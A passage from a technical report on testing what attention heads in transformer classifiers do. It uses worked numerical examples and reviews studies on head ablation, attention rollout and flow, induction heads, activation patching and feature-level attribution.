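Removing a head tests a different kind of claim, for example that head 2 does nothing useful because most of its weight is on "the". In zero ablation, the experimenter sets the head's output to zero. Mean ablation uses the head's average output over a dataset instead. A third possibility is to keep the head's value vectors and replace only its attention weights. The example shows how much the choice matters, if we suppose that head 1 has an average output of +0.30 over all reviews:

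| Intervention | Head 1 | Head 2 | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.40 | −0.15 | −0.275 |
| Head 1 set to zero | 0 | −0.15 | −0.075 |
| Head 2 set to zero | −0.40 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Both set to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Head 1 set to its mean | +0.30 | −0.15 | +0.075 |
| Equal weights in head 1 | −0.20 | −0.15 | −0.175 |
| Equal weights in head 2 | −0.40 | −0.15 | −0.275 |

Removing either head alone leaves the output negative, so someone who looked only at the predicted class would conclude that each head is unnecessary. Removing both leaves no predicted class. Heads that cancel each other, as on the word "cheap" earlier, cause the opposite error, because each seems to matter when removed alone even though removing both changes nothing.

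Zero and mean ablation disagree about head 1 because zero ablation compares the head's output with zero, while mean ablation compares it with the head's average output over reviews. Head 1 was unusually negative on this review compared with its average, by enough to decide the class. A head that gave the same output for every text would carry no information about the text, yet zero ablation of that head could change many decisions. Mean ablation would change none.

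Making the attention weights in head 2 equal leaves its output at exactly −0.15. On this review, the head's contribution therefore depends on its value scores and not on how it distributed its attention, which removing the whole head could not have shown.

In the best-known ablation study, *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) zeroed heads in BERT and in a translation model with 16 heads per layer. When they removed the translation model's 96 encoder heads one at a time, only 8 removals changed translation quality significantly, and 4 of those improved it. In most layers, one head was enough as long as the other layers kept all of theirs. In one layer that connects the two languages, however, keeping only one head lowered BLEU, a standard translation score, by more than 13 points from a baseline of about 36.

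Michel and colleagues found that most heads were dispensable one at a time. When they removed heads together from across the whole network, they could take out only about 20% in the translation model and 40% in BERT without noticeable harm. Performance fell sharply beyond that.

To choose the order, they averaged the absolute value of the gradient of the loss with respect to a switch on each head. They found it crucial to take the absolute value before averaging, because otherwise texts on which a head helps would offset texts on which it hurts. Heads also became unequal in importance only with training. In a smaller translation model, all heads mattered about equally during the first two passes over the data. From the tenth pass onwards, up to 40% of them could be removed with the model losing 10% to 15% of its score.

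In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) removed 38 of 48 encoder heads from an English–Russian translation model and lost only 0.15 BLEU. Their method learns a gate for each head and penalises open gates. It removed heads with a recognisable linguistic role last. The remaining heads can adapt because the gates close during training, so the result shows how few heads the task requires but doesn't show how many the original model was using.

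*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) examines head removal theoretically, using a simplified attention model in which each sequence has one relevant position. With H heads and F hidden features to detect, about H − F heads could be removed without much loss, leaving roughly one per feature. The paper draws this conclusion for variants of the softmax that let an irrelevant head reduce its attention weights. Under the ordinary softmax, irrelevant heads had to put their attention on irrelevant tokens, and the attention maps were noisy.

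A head with a clear attention map can also contribute little to the task. Bahador (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Fine-Tuned Vision Transformers on Distorted Images*, zeroed each head of an image model that locates a signal in a plot. Some early heads reliably picked out text or edges, but removing a head from the first three layers raised the error by only 0.11% on average. In the more important sixth layer, the average was still just 0.34%, so removing heads one at a time would make nearly every head in that model look dispensable.

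In the single-layer classifier, f is the mean of the heads' outputs, so removing any group of heads changes f by exactly the sum of their individual effects. Heads can appear redundant only because the sign of f can stay the same when f changes, and recording f itself avoids this problem.

### Replacing heads with short programs

One can test a claim about what a head attends to by writing the claim as a rule and replacing the head with it, which is a stricter test than deleting the head. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) did this for four language models in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*. They showed a larger language model samples of each head's attention weights and had it write a Python function that predicts the weights from the text alone. This produced 1,664 programs, one per head, for about $150.

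They scored a program by adding up the smaller of the predicted and actual weights at every entry, then dividing by the sum of the larger ones. A perfect match scores 1. In the main text, the best program in the collection for each head scored an average of 0.69 for GPT-2, 0.74 for TinyLlama and 0.79 for Llama-3B, but an appendix gives 0.61 for GPT-2 and 0.67 for TinyLlama. The programs fitted BERT's heads poorly. In GPT-2 and TinyLlama, the best program for a head was nearly always written for another head, which is a reason not to treat a program as a description of what distinguishes its head.

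Hayes and colleagues then replaced the best-matched heads' attention weights with weights computed by programs, leaving the value vectors unchanged. Replacing 25% of heads raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by as little as 16% on average across three models. Replacing 30% to 40% of heads did not significantly reduce performance on six sets of multiple-choice questions.

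Those figures need a comparison, because many heads can be removed with little effect anyway. Replacing the first 5% to 10% of heads with programs from the wrong category raised perplexity by over 1,000%, so the pattern clearly matters. Deleting the same heads was a tougher comparison. Programs did better than deletion at every level in GPT-2 and Llama-3B, but in TinyLlama the two were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or deleted. On the multiple-choice questions, the two were nearly equal in GPT-2 up to about half of the heads. Hayes and colleagues suspect that the heads they replaced first are largely attention sinks, and successfully replacing an attention sink is hardly evidence that the program explains anything.

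Even when substitute weights match a head's own weights well, the model has to be run with them to find out how much they change f. In the four-word review, equal weights match both heads equally well, with a score of 0.54, but substituting them changes f by 0.10 in head 1 and not at all in head 2.

Kadem and Zheng, whose review covers this line of work up to early 2026, consider ablation the strongest available method for testing what heads do. They conclude that heads are both specialised and redundant, that a head with a plausible attention pattern isn't necessarily causally important, and that heads interact, sometimes by suppressing one another. They credit Michel and colleagues with the estimate that 70% to 90% of BERT's heads can be removed, but the figure in that paper is 40%. They also warn that ablation can push a model into states it never normally enters, that rankings of heads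 change with the measure and the dataset, and that some "backup" heads become active only when another is missing. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) also cites work with learned gates in which a head's effect depends on the context.

The single-layer classifier cannot have backup heads. Each head computes its attention weights and values directly from the embeddings, so removing one head does not change the others. There is also no later layer that an unusual sum of head outputs could disturb.

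### A checking procedure for a single-layer classifier

These simplifications make it practical to check a heat map thoroughly. The first step below takes the least work, and each step can refute a different claim. All of them should use texts the model was not trained on.

1. Extract the [CLS] row of every head, including the weights on [CLS] itself and on padding. The rows can refute claims about where a head puts its weight, such as that head 2 attends to adjectives. They cannot show whether that weight mattered. If a row doesn't sum to 1, some positions are missing from it.

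2. Compute every token's contribution in every head and add them up. If the total differs from f, the model contains a part that the calculation has left out, such as a constant in the final layer, and the remaining steps should wait until it is found. If the total is right, the contributions can refute the claim that a heavily weighted word supported the predicted class. In the example they do so for "popular".

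3. Delete tokens by masking their attention, in order of weight, in order of contribution and at random, and count the removals until the class changes. This can refute the claim that the decision depended on a particular word. If the order by weight does no better than the random one over many texts, it also refutes the use of the heat map as a ranking. Repeating the deletions on the text itself, so that later words move up, shows how far the result depends on word positions.

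4. Ablate the heads singly and in every combination, with zero and with their mean outputs, and record f as well as the class. Six heads have 63 combinations, but the outputs from step 2 are enough to calculate them all without running the model again. A joint ablation can refute the claim that two heads are both dispensable. Equal weights, or a written rule, in place of a head's own weights can refute the claim that its particular pattern matters.

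5. Retrain the model from several other random starting points and repeat steps 1 to 3. Earlier steps concern one set of parameters, whereas this one can refute claims about the task, for example that "questionable" marks a review as negative. Heads have no fixed order, so head 1 in one run may correspond to head 4 in another, and it is easier to compare each word's total contribution. If the totals agree between runs while the heat maps differ, the heat maps reflect the random start and not the reviews.

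## What changes when layers are stacked

A contribution in the single-layer classifier belongs to a word because each value vector comes from one token and its position. In a model with two layers, this holds only for the first layer. Take the text "not bad" with [CLS] in front, and a model with one head per layer and no skip connections, normalisation or feed-forward networks. Every row of the first attention matrix now matters, not just the one for [CLS]:

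| Query position, layer 1 | Weight on [CLS] | Weight on "not" | Weight on "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| not | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| bad | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Suppose layer 1 replaces the vector at "bad" with an average in which "not" has a weight of 0.7 and "bad" only 0.2. In layer 2, only the [CLS] row affects the output. If its weights are 0.1 on [CLS], 0.1 on "not" and 0.8 on "bad", a heat map of this row would still make "bad" look like the main reason for the classification.

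Multiplying the layer-2 row by the layer-1 matrix traces the weights back to the input. "Not" gets 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.68, "bad" gets 0.21 and [CLS] gets 0.11. Suppose also that, after the value matrices of both layers and the final layer, "not" has a value score of +3, "bad" has −2 and [CLS] has 0. There are then two ways to split the output:

| Split | [CLS] | not | bad | Sum |
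|---|---|---|---|---|
| By position in layer 2 | +0.04 | +0.22 | +1.36 | 1.62 |
| By input token | 0 | +2.04 | −0.42 | 1.62 |

Both splits are exact for these attention weights. "Bad" supplies 84% of a favourable output when the output is split by position, but counts against the favourable class when it is split by token, where "not" more than makes up for it. The contribution formula from the single-layer model gives the split by position when applied to the last layer, so its terms no longer refer to words.

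The second split becomes unwieldy in larger models. At each layer, skip connections let information pass through any one head or bypass them all, and each combination of these routes across layers has its own value score. Six layers of six heads give 7^6, or 117,649, combinations, and BERT-base gives about 23 trillion. A backward pass with the attention weights held fixed can sum the scores without listing every combination, but in models with feed-forward networks the split is no longer exactly additive anyway.

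### How much tokens mix in BERT

Brunner and colleagues measured this mixing in BERT on 408 texts with an average of 58 tokens. They computed the gradient of each position's vector with respect to every input token and expressed each gradient's length as a share of the total. A position's own token had a median share of 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, another token had a larger share in 30% of cases.

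These figures suggest far more mixing than those of Kobayashi and colleagues, who put the share of other positions in a single layer of BERT at 18.8%. The difference is probably partly due to how mixing is measured. Brunner and colleagues add up each token's gradient length separately, so many small influences count in full even if they partly cancel.

Mixing does not erase a token's identity, however. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map to recover the input embedding from a position's vector, then looked for the nearest token in the same text. Even in the last layer, this found the right token 93% of the time. The word printed under a position in a heat map can therefore usually still be recovered from the vector, which also contains a good deal of information about the rest of the text.

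### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace attention back to the input using only the attention weights. Attention rollout multiplies the matrices as above, but first adjusts them for skip connections. Because a skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, Abnar and Zuidema add an identity matrix I to the attention matrix W, averaged over the heads, and halve the result so that each row sums to 1 again:

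A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

rollout = A_L × … × A_2 × A_1

The subscripts number the layers. In the example, the adjusted layer-2 row is 0.55, 0.05 and 0.40, and the adjusted layer-1 rows are (0.60, 0.20, 0.20), (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.35, 0.60). "Not" gets 0.55 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.35 = 0.295, and "bad" gets 0.3525. So adding the skip connections reverses the ranking of the two words.

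The equal split between W and I is a convention. It treats a layer's input and the output of its heads as equally large, whereas the measurements by Kobayashi and colleagues suggest a share of about 0.8 for the input in BERT. The result depends on this choice:

| Share of the skip connection | [CLS] | not | bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 (rollout) | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.20 |

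In their review of the weaknesses of Transformers, *In Transformer We Trust?*, Mondal and Jagtap (2026) write that rollout ignores skip connections. This is wrong for rollout as Abnar and Zuidema define it, which includes skip connections but gives them all the same weight.

### Attention flow

Attention flow uses the same adjusted weights as rollout but treats them as pipe capacities. An input token's score is the largest amount that can flow to it from the [CLS] position of the last layer. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so flow uses the minimum weight along a path, whereas rollout multiplies the weights.

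For "bad", the paths through the layer 1 positions of [CLS], "not" and "bad" can carry 0.20, 0.05 and 0.40, for a score of 0.65. The score of "not" is 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.35 = 0.60, and that of [CLS] is 0.65. The flow scores add up to 1.90, so they aren't shares, and they are closer together than the rollout scores. Abnar and Zuidema saw the same in trained models, where flow spread its scores over the set of most attended tokens while rollout was more focused.

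Flow also takes much more computation than rollout. By the paper's formulas, rollout takes on the order of d × n² steps for d layers and n tokens, while flow takes on the order of d² × n⁴. For six layers and 256 tokens, that is about 393,000 steps for rollout and 155 billion for flow, ignoring constants.

### How well the traced weights predict importance

Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a model with six layers of eight heads that predicts whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. It is right 96% of the time. They replaced each token in turn with an unknown-word marker, recorded the change in the probability of the correct class, and calculated its rank correlation with the [CLS] row of each map. The averages over 2,000 test sentences were:

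| Map | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Raw attention is a poor guide from the second layer on, and both methods improve on it there. But in the first layer, where each position still holds a single token, raw attention does about as well as six layers of rollout. Adding the skip connection lowers the first-layer figure from 0.69 to 0.32, which is odd because the connection adds only to the weight of [CLS] on itself and leaves the order of the other tokens unchanged. The lower figure presumably reflects the rank of [CLS].

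The advantage of rollout and flow over raw attention almost disappears on a task closer to this report's subject. For DistilBERT trained to classify the sentiment of film-review sentences, Abnar and Zuidema compared the last-layer maps with gradients on 100 examples. The correlations were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Abnar and Zuidema advise caution with rollout and flow because both simplify the model so much. In models with a causal mask, both also give more weight to the start of the text unless one corrects for it.

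Lopardo and colleagues also trained a deeper classifier on IMDb reviews, with six layers of six heads and an accuracy of 82.22%. For one review, which the model classified as negative, they compared the first layer's average attention with LIME's coefficients and found a correlation of −0.424. They attribute the minus sign to the predicted class, since attention weights are always positive while LIME gives negative coefficients to words that support a negative classification. The correlation between the weights and the absolute values of the coefficients was 0.672.

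Lopardo and colleagues take this as a sign of a significant relationship, and it fits the high first-layer figure for verb agreement. But it comes from a single review, and a correlation of 0.672 leaves more than half of the variance in the size of the coefficients unexplained. They have no formula for this model like the one for a single layer. They write that approximation errors can grow from layer to layer and that the assumptions behind the theorem may fail in deeper networks.

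### What multiplying the weights leaves out

In every layer, rollout and flow leave out the same things as a single heat map. Neither uses the value vectors, so a token can get a high score even if no later layer uses what it supplies. Neither produces signed scores. In the example, both methods give "not" and "bad" similar positive scores, although their contributions without skip connections were +2.04 and −0.42. Both methods also ignore the feed-forward networks, which can amplify or block the heads' output.

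Rollout also omits an effect that cannot occur in a single layer. Layer 1 changes both the vectors that layer 2 averages and the weights it uses to average them, because layer 2 computes its queries and keys from the same mixed vectors. Suppose "bad" has a weight of 0.8 in layer 2 only because layer 1 copied "not" to its position. Rollout uses the 0.8 but does not account for the influence of "not" on that weight.

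### Heads that use the output of other heads

Researchers call it composition when one head uses what an earlier head wrote into a position's vector. The later head can use this information in its values, as in the "not bad" example, or in its queries or keys, where it changes which positions get weight.

The standard case is the induction head, which continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If "Jane Austen" has occurred and the current token is "Jane", an induction head raises the probability of "Austen". This takes two steps:

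1. A head in the first layer puts its weight on the previous token and writes that token's identity into the current position. The vector at "Austen" now also records that "Jane" came before it.
2. At the second "Jane", a head in the next layer has a query that matches positions whose previous token was "Jane". It puts its weight on "Austen" and copies that word to the output.

*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two layers with one head each, and no feed-forward networks, are enough to implement a basic induction head. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) extends the analysis to induction heads that match several preceding tokens instead of one.

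The second head's attention map would show a high weight on "Austen" but not that this weight depends on the first head. A table of each head's direct effect on the output would not show the first head's role either. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports on a small model that solves such a task with 99.99% accuracy. The researchers cut the direct path from the first-layer heads to the output but kept the second layer's attention weights and value vectors unchanged. Accuracy fell by only 0.01 percentage points, so the first-layer heads matter almost entirely through their effect on the second layer.

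### What a single layer cannot do

A single layer cannot carry out the two steps, because within one layer a token's match never depends on its neighbours. In *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved a limit on any one-layer model by using the model as a means of communication. Suppose Alice has k bits and Bob wants one of them, but only Bob knows which. If Alice can send only one message and Bob cannot reply, she has to send all k bits.

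Alice and Bob build a sequence in which a marker precedes each of Alice's bits. The marker is "?" before the bit Bob wants and 0 before the others, and the sequence ends with another "?". A model that solves the induction task outputs the wanted bit at the end. In a single layer, Alice's bits affect each head's output only through their weighted average and their total weight, neither of which depends on Bob's markers. Alice could therefore send these numbers instead of her bits, which would take roughly h × m × p bits, where h is the number of heads, m the embedding size and p the precision of each number in bits. So h × m × p must grow at least in proportion to the input length, whereas a two-layer model needs only a fixed number of heads, a fixed embedding size and a precision that grows with the logarithm of the length.

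A single head with embeddings of 128 numbers at 32 bits each already gives a product of 4,096, so the theorem doesn't rule out the task for short texts, such as a window of 256 tokens. Sanford and colleagues also mention experiments by Bietti and colleagues in which one-layer models were hard to train on the task and two-layer models were not.

Negation sets a limit that applies even to two-word texts, at least for a classifier with one head. The sign of its output depends on a sum of one number per word and position, g, plus a constant c for [CLS] and the padding. To classify four short reviews correctly, it would need:

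- not bad: c + g(not) + g(bad) > 0
- very good: c + g(very) + g(good) > 0
- not good: c + g(not) + g(good) < 0
- very bad: c + g(very) + g(bad) < 0

The first two sums add up to the same total as the last two, and that total can't be both positive and negative, so the classifier must get at least one of the four reviews wrong, however long it trains. This argument does not apply to a layer with several heads, because each head has its own softmax denominator. In a two-layer model, the first layer can add information about "not" at the adjective's position, and the second layer can respond to the two words together.

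### Why a head attended to the word "a"

The Zambia case that Luger and colleagues found in Claude Haiku 3.5 shows composition in a production model. In a text about a trip to Zambia, a head reading from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" put a weight of 0.87 on the word "a". To find out why, they broke down the match between the two positions into features, which are directions in the model's vectors that tend to have a recognisable meaning. The largest term paired a feature for Ivory Coast at "Ivory" with one for Zambia at "a".

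The only earlier word related to Zambia was "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, so Luger and colleagues searched for heads that put weight on "chikumbuso" from the position of "a". They found one in an earlier layer, and its output contained exactly the Zambian features that the later head used in its keys.

Luger and colleagues then replaced "Ivory Coast" with other names. The weight on "a" fell to 0.10 for Lusaka, Zambia's capital, about as low as for Zambia, while the median for the other 51 African countries was 0.27. The head evidently gives less weight to a place that belongs with the current one. They also computed the head's vectors for short prompts, each naming one country or city, and subtracted the average from each vector. A country's query vector then pointed away from the key vectors of its own cities, with an average cosine similarity of −0.47, and was nearly unrelated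 to those of foreign cities.

A heat map would only have shown a high weight on an article. Even after this much analysis, Luger and colleagues consider the head only partly understood, because many of the texts that activate it don't clearly fit the pattern.

### Accurate models with dissimilar attention

Bracket languages, also called Dyck languages, are a good test of attention maps because the correct algorithm is known. Every bracket must close in the right order, so "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. A program would keep a stack of open brackets. The most recent unmatched bracket determines which closing bracket may come next, so one might expect attention to go to it. According to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a single layer of fixed size cannot recognise these languages at every length, so the smallest useful model has two layers.

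Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, trained two-layer models with one head per layer on sequences of fewer than 28 brackets, with two types of bracket and up to four levels of nesting. All predicted the closing bracket with at least 97% accuracy, but most did not have the expected attention pattern. They then trained each design from 40 random starting points and compared the attention matrices on one 16-bracket sequence by adding up the squared differences between their entries. The average difference between two trained models was 2.20 with position vectors and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 between two purely random attention patterns.

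So the models' patterns differed from one another almost as much as random ones would, though this doesn't mean that each pattern was noise. Most of the variation disappeared when Wen and colleagues fixed the first layer's output to contain only each bracket's type and depth, and the average difference fell to 0.24. They suspect that this constraint leaves training with fewer ways to solve the task.

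Their theory explains why the patterns are so free. A matched pair of brackets has no effect on what may come next, so its two halves have to cancel in the second layer. For models with the fixed first layer, they prove that perfect prediction at every length requires

exp(m_open) v_open + exp(m_close) v_close = 0

where m is a bracket's match with the current query and v is its value vector, up to a part that normalisation removes. This is a condition on weight times value, not on the weights alone. If the opening bracket has five times the weight of the closing one, the value vector of the closing bracket has to be five times as long and point the other way. Uniform attention also satisfies the condition when the two value vectors are exact opposites, and models that Wen and colleagues trained with uniform attention were over 99% accurate.

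The trained models did much worse on sequences of 400 to 500 brackets, so they had not learned the full algorithm. Models that violated the condition more were less accurate on these sequences, and adding a loss term that encouraged balance improved accuracy. A measure that combines weights and values therefore gave information about what the models had learned.

### Activation patching and an elliptic-curve classifier

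Activation patching tests where information is in a deep model by copying vectors between two runs. In the "not bad" example, suppose a second text reads "very bad", "very" has a value score of 0 and the attention weights stay the same. Its output is −0.42, compared with 1.62 for "not bad". Copying the vector at "bad" after layer 1 from the first run into the second raises the output to 1.26. The normalised effect is

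(patched − second run) / (first run − second run) = (1.26 + 0.42) / (1.62 + 0.42) = 0.82

Copying the embedding of "bad" before layer 1 has no effect because it is the same in both texts. Copying the first word's embedding has an effect of 1. These results show that layer 1 moved most of the relevant information from "not" to the position of "bad".

*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (Konda, 2026) compares patching with attention in a two-layer classifier of elliptic curves, which are equations such as y² = x³ + ax + b. The classifier must distinguish curves of rank 0, which have finitely many rational solutions, from curves of rank 1, which have infinitely many. Its input is 128 numbers, a_1 to a_128. For nearly every prime p, a_p is p + 1 minus the number of points on the curve modulo p, and the values at composite positions follow from those at primes.

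Konda trained the model from 50 random starting points. Accuracy averaged 98.7% on rank 0 and 99.5% on rank 1, and any two models agreed on at least 98.8% of the test curves. Of the 200 first-layer heads, 198 gave more weight to prime positions than to composite ones, which makes mathematical sense. Which primes mattered was another question. In one representative model, Konda averaged the patching effects over 200 pairs of curves and set them beside the weights of one first-layer head:

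| Input | Patching effect | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|
| a_31 | 0.034 | below 0.01 |
| a_13 | 0.031 | 0.095 |
| a_19 | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| a_7 | 0.018 | 0.069 |
| a_11 | below 0.01 | 0.101 |

The input with the largest effect gets almost no attention weight, while the most heavily weighted input has little effect. Three composite positions are also among the ten with the largest effects. Konda concludes that attention correctly gives the coarse explanation that primes matter but doesn't identify the most important ones.

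The coarse result is well supported because it holds across all 50 models. The evidence for the mismatch at individual primes is weaker. The weights come from only one of the four heads in that layer, so another head may use a_31, or a_31's value score may make up for its low weight. The effects are also small and close together.

Konda's analysis of the second feed-forward network is another reason for caution, because the patching effects disagree with a neuron's weights there as well as with attention. The neuron that best tells the ranks apart weights each a_p almost exactly in proportion to log(p)/p, a known formula for estimating the rank. That gives a_11 about twice the weight of a_31. Typical values of a_p grow with the square root of p, which narrows the gap, but a_11 should still matter slightly more than a_31.

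The heads directly account for only a small part of the output. The second feed-forward network contributed 7.5 times as much as an individual head on average, and all heads together accounted for less than 15% of the variance. The heads are still essential because only they can move information to the [CLS] position.

### The cost of tracing information

Deleting words from the text works with any number of layers and takes one extra run per word. It shows which words a decision depended on, but not how their effect reached the output. Methods that trace that path require more computation.

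For each pair of texts, activation patching needs a separate run for every position in every layer. With BERT-base and a text of 256 tokens, that is 3,072 runs per pair. Choosing the pairs also takes care. Patching between "not bad" and "very bad" isolates the negation but can't reveal anything about "bad", which is the same in both.

Relevance propagation needs only about as much computation as a backward pass. Mondal and Jagtap describe a version by Chefer and colleagues that starts from the score of one class and passes it back layer by layer, dividing it among the inputs of each operation so that the total stays the same. It covers skip connections and non-linear functions. Unlike rollout, it gives a different map for each class, so in an image with several objects it can highlight only the one that belongs to the chosen class. But someone has to specify a rule for every type of operation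 in the network. Preserving the total also doesn't make the division unique, just as completeness did not for integrated gradients.

Feature-level attribution is the only one of these methods that shows which features produce an attention weight, as in the Zambia case. Luger and colleagues can compute such attributions in real time, but only because they already have a crosscoder with 10 million features for Claude Haiku 3.5. A crosscoder is a separate network trained to rewrite a model's internal vectors as sums of features, and another model would need its own. Each attribution also covers only one pair of positions in one text, which is why the results did not reveal the year head's cut-off at 1986.
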